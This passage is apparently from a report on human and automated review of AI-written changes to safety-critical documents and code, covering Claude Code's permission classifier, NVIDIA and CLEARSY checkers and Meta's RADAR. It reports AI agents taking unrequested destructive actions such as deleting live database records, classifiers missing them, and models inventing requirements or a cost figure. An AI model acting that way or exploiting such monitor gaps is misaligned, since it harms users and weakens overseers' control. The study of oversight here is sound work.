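In all these experiments, people read requirements and decided what was wrong with them, as an approver does. Given the low detection rates, we shouldn't assume that a qualified reader will find most of the mistakes in a document. A reviewer checking one highlighted sentence would probably do better, since the inspectors had to search whole specifications. But the approver has to search in much the same way for anything the highlighting leaves out.

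The Florence result applies less directly to an approval gate, where the AI has usually written the text. The approver may have no independent draft to compare it with and may judge the AI's work by its fluency. If the AI also explains or checks its own edit, the approver's position is closer to the students'. Broccia and colleagues recommend keeping language models out of the first search for flaws and using them afterwards, for example to review the finished inspection. This agrees with the case for human-first hazard analysis, but they didn't test that order within a single inspection.

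The inspectors were also novices with only moderate confidence in their English. An experienced safety engineer has more knowledge to help them reject bad advice, but perhaps also more reason to hurry. Snake is not safety-critical, and the models are now old. A newer model might give better advice, but reviewers might check it less if it were right more often.

The biggest difference is perhaps in the kinds of flaws. Language models rarely write "if possible" into a requirement when asked for a clear one. They are more likely to drop a condition, as in the earlier air sensor requirement. An inspector in Florence might have marked the original sentence for "should" and the passive voice. The AI's rewrite removed both, but it also removed the condition about a failed sensor, which made the requirement dangerous. The rewrite would still look better than the original to an inspector checking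 only for the nine types of flaw.

### Testing a gate with seeded errors

Published detection rates come from other documents and other reviewers, so a project has to measure its own reviewers. Suppose a pump manufacturer inserts 20 wrong edits into the normal flow of AI proposals, and the reviewer stops 18 of them. The observed detection rate is 90 percent, but the reviewer's true rate may differ because the test is short.

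The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the reviewer's detection rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent. A reviewer who catches 68 percent of errors in the long run would have about a 2.5 percent chance of stopping 18 or more out of 20, and one who catches 99 percent would have about the same chance of stopping 18 or fewer. If the AI proposes 100 wrong edits in a year, the reviewer might therefore miss anywhere from 1 to 32 of them. The test rules out a very poor reviewer but doesn't show that the detection rate is high.

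More seeded errors narrow the interval slowly:

| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **18 of 20** | 90% | 68–99% |
| **90 of 100** | 90% | 82–95% |
| **180 of 200** | 90% | 85–94% |

A project may only need to show that its reviewers catch more than 90 percent of errors. By the earlier formula, 29 seeded errors are enough for 95 percent confidence if the reviewers catch them all. Allowing one miss requires 46 errors, and allowing two requires 61. The project must choose the number of errors beforehand, because the confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding errors until the result looks good.

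A project would need a much larger test to find out whether an AI assistant makes reviewers worse at finding errors. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in their detection rate from 80 to 72 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need roughly 440 independent seeded errors with the assistant and 440 without it. Giving the same 20 errors to 22 reviewers wouldn't be equivalent, because an error that is hard for one reviewer is probably hard for the others.

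The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found nine real errors during the same test, a detection rate of 90 percent implies a total of about ten, with one still in the documents. A rate of 68 percent implies about 13, with four remaining. The estimate assumes that the inserted faults represent the real ones, as Kantorowitz and colleagues state. A project that inserts only misspelt units will therefore learn little about how well its reviewers detect lost conditions.

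The project should therefore collect the mistakes its AI assistant has made and seed errors of the same kinds: a dropped condition, a wrong number with a valid citation, or a change made in four places out of five. It should also report each kind separately. If the 20 errors included four omissions and the reviewer's two misses were both omissions, the reviewer caught all 16 of the other errors but only two of the four omissions. The interval for two out of four runs from 7 to 93 percent, so the project knows almost nothing about how well the reviewer catches omissions.

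The test also needs correct edits, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors. If half the edits in a special test session are wrong, reviewers will expect errors and read closely, but at a working gate perhaps one edit in fifty is wrong, and approval fatigue may set in. Mixing the seeded errors into ordinary work over several weeks gives a more realistic result, provided reviewers have agreed to such tests and don't know which edits are seeded.

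A seeded error that the reviewer misses must never reach the baseline. The manufacturer could keep a list of seeded edits, hidden from reviewers, and set the document system to block any commit of an edit on the list, even one with a valid signature. It should check that the block works before the test begins, since a failure would put a deliberate mistake into the approved requirements for a pump.

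## Approval prompts in Claude Code: a test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested approval prompts in Claude Code with 1,053 reviewers, but with only one seeded error per reviewer. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it stops before many commands and shows a permission prompt, which the programmer approves or refuses. In auto mode, a language model used as a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the results as a reason for switching users to auto mode.

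### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a coding environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one harmless prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

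The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the testers' rate is about 12 to 16 percent, so the gap isn't due to chance.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

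| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6 percent. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 percent, so the testers added only 0.6 percentage points.

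The testers also helped least where the classifier failed, refusing only 5 percent of the commands it allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, much as some faults escaped every team in the railway inspections. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few hard ones that appeared in many sessions could account for the overlap.

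The 89.6 percent also depends on the classifier having a veto. In many gates, an automated warning goes to a person who can overrule it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement on people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. For one group, a model reviewed every action first. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who still approved 46 percent of them.

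Another of Yan's groups decided on all 18 actions without a model's help and stopped 59.6 percent of the excessive ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. The prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. Approval prompts can therefore work much better than they did for Anthropic's testers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because some of Yan's excessive actions were mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved and many users might welcome.

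### Fatigue accounts for only some of the misses

In Anthropic's test, about 17 percent of testers refused a dangerous command that appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent refused one that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have got through more prompts, which would lower the late refusal rate even if nobody grew tired.

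Fatigue accounts for few of the misses, even if it caused the whole decline. At a constant refusal rate of 17 percent, the testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Cutting an approver's queue from sixty edits to ten may therefore prevent the decline but leave most of the misses.

Part of the cause may be that prompts don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, analysed 290 incident reports and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 (some of them among the 80), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt may name a script, for example, without showing what the script does. A document gate would have the same weakness if it asked an approver to accept "edit to section 6.4"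 without showing the text.

According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. These shortcuts serve much the same purpose as the accept-all buttons in document editors.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, including 65 who worked on safety-critical systems. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of seven types of action. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review.

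Developers who inspected highlighted changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review. Highlighting may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may use it more. The survey relies on self-reports and can't separate these explanations.

### Why a rejection isn't a caught error

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but neither figure measures how often users catch bad proposals.

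Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones, and a user refuses 30. The approval rate is 97 percent whether those 30 include all 10 dangerous prompts or none of them.

A user may also reject a plan with no errors, perhaps because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54 percent when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent said they stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

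Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. The records of a document gate can be ambiguous in a similar way. An engineer who rejects a change to "10 seconds" may think the number is wrong or want to wait until the matching test is ready. If the gate prompts for a reason, the project can count the rejections that stopped an error separately from the rest.

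It may still be better for people to review plans than single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems in use and finds that most ask the user about individual commands or calls. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished changes. For a specification, the plan could list every passage the AI intends to edit. A reviewer who knows that a stopping time appears in five places might notice that the plan lists only four. None of these studies measured whether people catch more errors in plans than in single actions.

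### The classifier's own mistakes

The classifier's 89 percent means little without its rate of false blocks. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for the 1,053-person test, or say how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, reports results from three other tests:

| Test material | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|
| **10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work** | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
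| **52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions** | Missed 17% |
| **1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data** | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 percent corresponds to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 to 30 percent.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check flags 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders only the flagged ones. The second check reduces the false blocks to 0.4 percent, but it also clears some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6 to 17 percent. A document gate that sends an AI's warnings to a second AI for confirmation could face the same trade-off.

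In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of changes may not have agreed to overwriting the project's history. Similarly, the engineer in the earlier air sensor example asked the AI to tighten the wording, not to remove a condition.

Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that a persuasive explanation can't lead it to allow a bad action. When Anthropic included those explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier performed worse on the real cases. Human reviewers could compare an edit with its source before they read the AI's explanation, although Anthropic didn't test this on people.

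### From commands to engineering text

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test to justify a change in the product, so it had an interest in the outcome. It recorded the testers' decisions, but its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent comment on his weblog, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. He also points to the 11 percent of commands that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resistance to hostile instructions.

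The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer whose signature makes them responsible for a pump requirement has more reason to read it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic's data from real sessions avoid this problem. They cover sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4 percent. But this wasn't an experiment, and people who used auto mode may have been doing different work. Two other limitations are that a model graded the harm and that the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

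The detection rate could be higher or lower for errors in engineering text than for dangerous commands. Most testers who missed the dangerous command probably failed to read the prompt or think about it, since a proper reading would presumably have shown them the danger. A wrong temperature limit can look sensible even to an engineer who reads it closely, and can only be detected by comparing it with its source, so such errors could be missed even more often. But document approvers might read more carefully, because reading the change is their task, whereas a prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

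The classifier's rate is even less informative about documents, because its rules cover actions such as destroying data or leaking secrets, and a wrong braking distance breaks none of them. In the version the March post describes, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control. If a specification is a text file in that folder, an agent in auto mode can rewrite it without a prompt or a classifier check, which leaves the review before the merge as the only check on the new text.

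Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The March post adds that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully examines every action. The human detection rate of 13.6 percent is compatible with this advice, because the test measured how people respond to routine prompts, not how well they review a change they know is critical. Nobody has published a comparable figure for critical changes in Claude Code, so a project that relies on careful review needs its own evidence that its reviewers provide it.

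### AI-written documentation in open-source projects

Field data on documentation are closer to the subject, although the documents are mostly software guides. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into a project. They found that AI agents had submitted 1,478 documentation pull requests to popular projects on the hosting service GitHub, and people had submitted 519. The sample covers only projects that had received work from agents, so it doesn't show how common AI-written documentation is overall. Twenty-nine percent of the agents' documentation requests didn't change any documentation files.

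The study gives no merge rate. It instead looked at 119 files in which a person made the next change after an agent, and compared how many lines the agent had added with how many the person deleted:

- In 41 files, or 34.5 percent, the person deleted nothing.
- In 17 files, or 14.3 percent, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added.
- In the 102 files where deletions didn't exceed the agent's additions, which include the 41, an average of 86.8 percent of the added lines remained.

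Yamasaki and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt how closely people check the agents' text. It could also mean that the text was good. The count doesn't separate the agent's deleted lines from older ones, and it excludes additions, so a person who added a missing warning would appear to have changed nothing. There is also no matching figure for text that people wrote. The study shows that people often leave an agent's documentation unchanged, but not how many mistakes remain in it.

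### Twice the output, thinner review

More output can weaken review even if each reviewer works as hard as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

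Total volume grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. He and colleagues counted a human review as substantive if it included a written comment, and as a silent approval if it didn't.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A substantive human review** | 39% | 21% |
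| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, so nearly all of the decline in human review was in substantive reviews. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before.

Unexamined work grew faster than its share of pull requests, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had about 310. The number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without a comment from any of the company's reviewers quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

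A silent approval doesn't prove the reviewer was careless, since a correct change may need no comment. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss many defects, and that the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

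The company could relieve its reviewers by replacing human reviews with automated ones. A medical device manufacturer can't do this with controlled documents, because a person must approve each change. If an AI doubles the number of proposed edits and the number of approvers stays the same, approvers have half as much time for each edit. The approval records would still be complete, so the manufacturer would have to track the time per edit or the share of approvals with comments to notice that edits were getting less review.

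### Can people do the oversight that policies assign them?

Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), published in a law journal in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government decisions. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the effective oversight these policies depend on.

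He also argues that such a policy can do harm. It gives officials a false sense of security, so they examine the algorithm less closely, and it lets agencies escape responsibility when the algorithm fails. A company could misuse an approval gate in the same way. A manager might accept a poor drafting assistant because an engineer signs every edit, then blame the engineer when a mistake gets through.

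Green allows that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked, so his objection depends partly on evidence. Engineering reviewers have some advantages over the officials he has in mind. They can often compare a proposed requirement with a written source, and they can reject it before it affects anyone. The results from Anthropic's testers support Green's doubts about routine approvals, but they don't establish how effectively trained engineers can review edits when they have the right documents.

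Some later work replies by asking when oversight succeeds. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions for it and compares them with the EU AI Act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four such conditions, which translate readily to an approval gate:

- **Causal power:** the approver's rejection actually stops the commit.
- **Epistemic access:** the approver has the source passages and the hazard analysis, and understands them.
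- **Self-control:** the approver isn't too tired to judge the edit.
- **Fitting intentions:** the approver wants to find mistakes, and isn't just trying to clear the queue.

As far as they knew, Anthropic's testers met the first condition, since they could refuse any prompt. They may not have met one or more of the other three, but the study can't show which. A manufacturer can enforce the first condition with software and largely meet the second by displaying the right documents. The last two depend on workload and incentives, which managers control.

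Telling people about the danger may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't know of any. This suggests that a warning in a training course is weak evidence that people approve actions carefully. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, and knowing about security or privacy problems isn't the same as knowing about automation bias.

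*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* proposes designing oversight institutions on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. For an approval gate, this would mean checking the approvers as well as the AI, for example by planting errors to see whether the approvers catch them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who can actually monitor a system and intervene may provide better oversight than someone who approves each decision perfunctorily. A manufacturer that must approve every change to its controlled documents can't replace approval with monitoring, but it could add monitoring by having a second engineer re-examine a random sample of approved edits each month, with enough time to trace each one to its source.

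## Automated checks before human approval: NVIDIA's requirements reviewer and railway data validation

When reviewers have more edits than they can read closely, a project can run automated checks first and leave people the questions the checks can't answer. The checker may be a language model, whose results can vary, or a program that applies written rules. NVIDIA has built a language model reviewer for car software requirements, while the French engineering company CLEARSY uses a rule-based solver for train-control data.

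### An AI reviewer that can't edit

In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a tool that reviews the software requirements specification for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for the computers in cars. They presented it in June at a London workshop of the ELISA Project, which works on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

NVIDIA's plan has three layers: an AI generator drafts documents, an AI reviewer checks the drafts, and a person decides. NVIDIA is starting with the reviewer, which checks requirements that people wrote. It grades a requirement but can't edit it, so it may mislead an engineer but can't put a wrong number into the specification. NVIDIA intends to add the generator only after the reviewer is reliable. The slides include no detection rate that would count as reliable.

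The main argument for automation is scale. Thousands of documents and other work products can form tens of millions of pairs that might contradict each other. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that manual review would take tens of thousands of engineering days, but even this may be optimistic. To review 20 million pairs in 20,000 days, an engineer would have to check 1,000 pairs a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour day.

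The NVIDIA paper calls its reviewers "deterministic", which normally means that the same input always produces the same output, but here the word describes the process around the language model. Five of the tool's eight phases are deterministic: starting the service, validating the request, retrieving the requirements, saving the results and loading them into a database. Two phases that prepare and combine the model's input are partly deterministic. In the remaining phase, language models produce the verdict, which can differ between runs. The fixed process helps engineers establish which version of a requirement the model read, but the verdict can still be wrong.

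NVIDIA expects to classify the reviewer under ISO 26262 as TI2 and TD1, which gives TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. It is TI2 because it can fail to report an error. The TD1 rating relies on the tool's design, checks on its input and output, rules for using it, and later development work that might reveal a missed error. NVIDIA also prohibits using the reviewer as the only evidence that a requirement is adequate, but a project can claim that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help.

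This condition is hard to reconcile with the argument about scale. If engineers can't read everything, they will be tempted to skip the requirements that the AI passed, which greatly weakens the claim that somebody would notice its misses. If they do read everything, the tool may find additional errors but won't save much reading. It could help most with pairs of requirements that nobody would otherwise have compared. A correct warning about such a pair reveals a problem that reviewers would probably have missed, but getting no warning is weak evidence that the pair is consistent.

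The slides contain no detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with human reviewers. They mention a set of reference answers for measuring the tool and warn that common measures of text similarity can misjudge safety-critical details. For example, a requirement with "10 minutes" instead of "10 seconds" has almost the same wording as the correct one.

In the same session, Charrier (2026) argued in *AI-Based Tooling* that projects need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes, because AI results are approximations. ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists an aviation document, ED-324, that a joint working group planned to publish at the end of 2026. According to the ELISA Project, one presenter at the workshop warned the audience to disregard a plausible cost comparison in his slides because an AI search tool had made it up.

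### The price of false alarms

NVIDIA tunes its reviewer to miss as few defects as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. The economics seem to favour this. Shefa and colleagues cite estimates that, compared with fixing a requirements error at the requirements stage, correcting it costs about 8 times as much during design, 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. If a flaw takes one hour to fix at the requirements stage and 100 hours during integration, spending 15 minutes on each alert is worthwhile even if only about one alert in 400 is real.

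However, this calculation assumes that an engineer examines the 399th false alarm as carefully as the first, which approval fatigue makes unlikely. An engineer who starts dismissing alerts without reading them will also dismiss the real one, so the reviewer's high detection rate will no longer provide any protection.

A false finding can also introduce an error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes language models that rejected correct code for violating requirements the models had invented. If an AI reviewer wrongly reported that a pump specification lacked a condition, an engineer might add it and delay an alarm that had worked properly. Di Miscio and Saracino's risk analysis includes the possibility that an engineer misinterprets a false finding, with a potential effect on safety.

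One of their remedies for false alarms is ensemble voting, in which several model runs or different models check the same requirement. This can conflict with the aim of missing few defects. Suppose a model detects a subtle flaw in 30 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent. If at least two of three runs must flag it, the chance of an alert falls to 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 22 percent. If one flag is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, but false alarms also increase. Majority voting improves detection only for flaws that the model finds in more than half of its runs.

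The full three-layer plan has another weakness. Shefa and colleagues warn that combining language models in specialised roles may compound their deficiencies. If the generator drops a condition and the reviewer doesn't flag the omission, the engineer receives a bad requirement that an automated check appears to support.

### Train-control data: a solver decides, people review

CLEARSY has an ordinary program make the final decision on formal rules. The data are for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed using information from trackside equipment, including transponders called balises. Wrong data can result in wrong instructions to a train even if the software works perfectly.

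In December 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS passed through a turnout at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. BEA-TT published the official investigation as *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021). According to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026), the investigators recommended using verification, testing and formal proof tools when evaluating the validation of ETCS data. The railway software standard EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at every safety integrity level. Its predecessor, EN 50128, gave them the weaker rating of "recommended" at the two lowest levels.

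In CLEARSY's pipeline, Claude drafts formal rules from the ETCS specifications and helped write the programs that convert track data into a form the solver can read. The solver checks the data against the rules and returns OK or a counterexample. People review everything Claude wrote. Unlike NVIDIA's reviewer, the solver is certified under EN 50128 for use in verifying software up to the highest integrity level, but the conversion programs are not certified.

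One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver compares every relevant pair and reports any that are too close, which takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database. Before CLEARSY keeps such a rule, a person reviews it as set out in this row of the project's review table:

| Item under review | Reviewer | Reference | Reasons to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
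| **Rule drafted by the AI** | Specialist in the B mathematical language | The matching ETCS clause and the project's style guide | The rule covers more or less than the clause, the solver reports a type error, or the units don't match |

The units are easy to get wrong because the solver multiplies distances by 100, so 5 metres becomes 500. If the AI wrote 5 instead, the solver would report that balises 5 centimetres apart complied with the rule. Some early drafts of distance rules contained unscaled values.

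The published rule also shows why a reviewer needs the original clause. It compares only balises on the same edge, a segment of track between two nodes in the model. If two balises were 3 metres apart on opposite sides of a node, the rule wouldn't compare them. Lecomte and Germain list distance checks across edges among the rules CLEARSY still has to write.

The table shows who is responsible for each check, but does not yet show how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. A later study will report how many items reviewers accepted, rejected or reworked, and how much effort this took.

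In an early test of the solver, Lecomte and Germain applied 42 rules to a dataset with deliberately planted errors. The data satisfied 28 rules and violated seven, and each violation matched a planted error. The other seven rules, such as one about loops in a dataset without loops, had nothing to check. The solver marked these "NONE" instead of "OK", which prevents engineers from mistaking an unused rule for a successful check. But the paper doesn't give the total number of planted errors, so the detection rate is unknown.

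The main example of a blocked AI error is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Claude wrote a scenario file that looked correct, but CLEARSY's train simulator rejected it because it lacked two required digital fingerprints. This doesn't show that the simulator would reject a complete file with a dangerous speed limit.

### Which errors can a formal check settle?

Formal checks work well when an error breaks a written rule and the program has all the data it needs. The following examples are invented, but CLEARSY's pipeline covers similar checks:

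| Error | Example | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | A balise refers to a piece of track that doesn't exist | Reject the file |
| **Wrong unit or type** | A distance has the wrong scale | Report it if the rules define the type or a suitable range |
| **Contradiction** | A message declares four track sections but lists three | Report the mismatch |
| **Well formed but wrong** | The data allow 160 km/h through a turnout built for 100 | Accept it unless another rule compares the two speeds |

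A solver can also detect contradictions between the rules themselves. If one rule requires two balises to be at least 5 metres apart and another requires them to be at most 4 metres apart, no layout can satisfy both. The solver can prove this, but an engineer has to decide which rule is wrong.

An engineer could add a rule that compares the permitted speed with the turnout's limit. This rule would catch the last error in the table if the data contained the correct limit. But if someone had copied 160 km/h into both fields from the same faulty drawing, the values would agree and the program would accept them.

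A language model may flag such a value as unusual, as Claude did with the impossible brake requirement in Ji's example. This can complement a formal check, but the model may also miss the problem or reject a sound value. Someone who understands the system still has to judge what the requirement means.

Formal checks also have gaps in coverage. Lecomte and Germain found 147 rules in four ETCS specifications, and the track model contains enough information to check 43. CLEARSY had formalised 22 of the 147 (15 percent), along with 60 engineering and internal consistency rules. Checking many of the remaining rules would require a simulation of the train's onboard computer, more detailed decoding of its messages, or knowledge of operating procedures. Even if the data passed all 82 formalised rules, most of the rules in the specifications would remain unchecked.

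### When human code breaks more rules

Automated checks can also favour AI-written work for the wrong reasons. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a coding assistant for the car parts supplier AUMOVIO. The paper compares AI-generated functions with code that AUMOVIO's engineers wrote before the company introduced the assistant. The test covered 574 functions in C and 248 in C++.

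Their checkers looked for violations of coding rules, such as testing a value before using it, and of architecture rules, which concern how parts of the software fit together. The table gives the average number of violations per function for the human code and three of the five AI setups:

| Code | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human production code** | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
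| **Qwen3-32B, prompting only** | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| **Qwen3-32B, trained on selected company code** | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, prompting only** | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

All five AI setups broke fewer C rules than the engineers did. But the checkers search for text patterns within each function, while the engineers could take the rest of the program into account, so Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the engineers wrote worse code.

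For example, a function may receive the memory address of an engine reading. If the address is empty, using it can crash the program. The AI usually adds a check inside the function. An engineer may leave it out because the code that calls the function already does the same check. The pattern checker can't detect the caller's check, so it counts a violation. Adding the check everywhere would improve the score but would also use memory and make the program's timing harder to analyse.

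The human code scored best on the C++ coding rules, which gave more weight to conventions that AUMOVIO's engineers follow routinely. The models had an advantage too, because their prompts included the same rules that the checkers used to score them. The researchers didn't test whether the generated functions compiled, passed tests or met their requirements, so a function with no violations could still do the wrong thing.

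Style checkers for written requirements can have the same weakness, and would probably score the earlier air sensor rewrite higher than the original. An approval gate can use the score to find awkward wording, but a good score doesn't justify skipping the comparison with the source.

Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers run the checker directly instead of leaving the AI to decide whether to run it. They argue that a model is poorly suited to judge whether a function it wrote needs scrutiny. They also recommend separating the generator from the checker to avoid correlated errors. A document gate should likewise run its required checks on every proposed edit, regardless of what the drafting assistant recommends.

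### The case for minimal human intervention

Some engineers would let automated checks replace most human reviews. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes an automotive toolchain in which AI designs the software architecture, writes code and tests, and carries out reviews. The project would classify every AI tool under ISO 26262 and check the results with established methods such as static analysis, which examines code without running it, and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute. Slotosch argues that only a minimal number of human interventions would be needed.

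This could give people more time for difficult decisions, and a program doesn't tire after repeated checks. But Slotosch acknowledges that the proposal is primarily theoretical, and it has no practical implementation. Static analysis and coverage also can't establish that a requirement is right. If a requirement wrongly specifies a 10-minute delay before an alarm sounds, tests that expect the same delay could execute every line of the program and pass.

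Slotosch has a business interest in the proposal. He co-founded Validas, which helps companies qualify tools, and a toolchain with fewer human checks would need more tools that people can trust. This is a reason to want results from someone else, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

His company, Validas, points out in *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* that checking the output of a TCL1 tool can cost more than qualifying the tool. It also says that tools used to verify AI models typically need full qualification at TCL3, because their errors can hide defects. By the same reasoning, NVIDIA's reviewer would need qualification if engineers stopped reading the requirements it had passed. Qualifying a language model for that role would be difficult, so most of the savings would have to come from conventional checkers with narrow, testable tasks.

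### RADAR: approval without a human reviewer

Meta has gone further with ordinary software, where its Risk Aware Diff Auto Review system (RADAR) can merge some code changes without human review. Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the growing volume of code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers were submitting 51 percent more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the average change had roughly doubled in size.

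RADAR sorts changes by their source and applies different criteria to each kind. An AI-generated change usually has to pass these checks:

- **Track record.** Meta stores the instructions for recurring AI tasks in "runbooks". Before RADAR can merge changes from a runbook, the runbook needs 60 days without a production incident, a low rate of reversals and human rejections, and enough merged changes to judge it by. A daily limit also applies.
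- **Exclusions.** RADAR leaves out open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, and changes that require additional reviews.
- **Risk score.** A machine learning model predicts whether the change will cause an incident. Changes from approved runbooks must be among the safest 50 percent, and those from other AI sources among the safest 20 percent.
- **AI review.** A language model must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

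Meta's divisions can adjust the thresholds, and one effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI review. An approved AI change waits a set period, during which a person can still reject it. The default is stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5 percent qualify. People review some of these changes after the merge, and the others need no human review.

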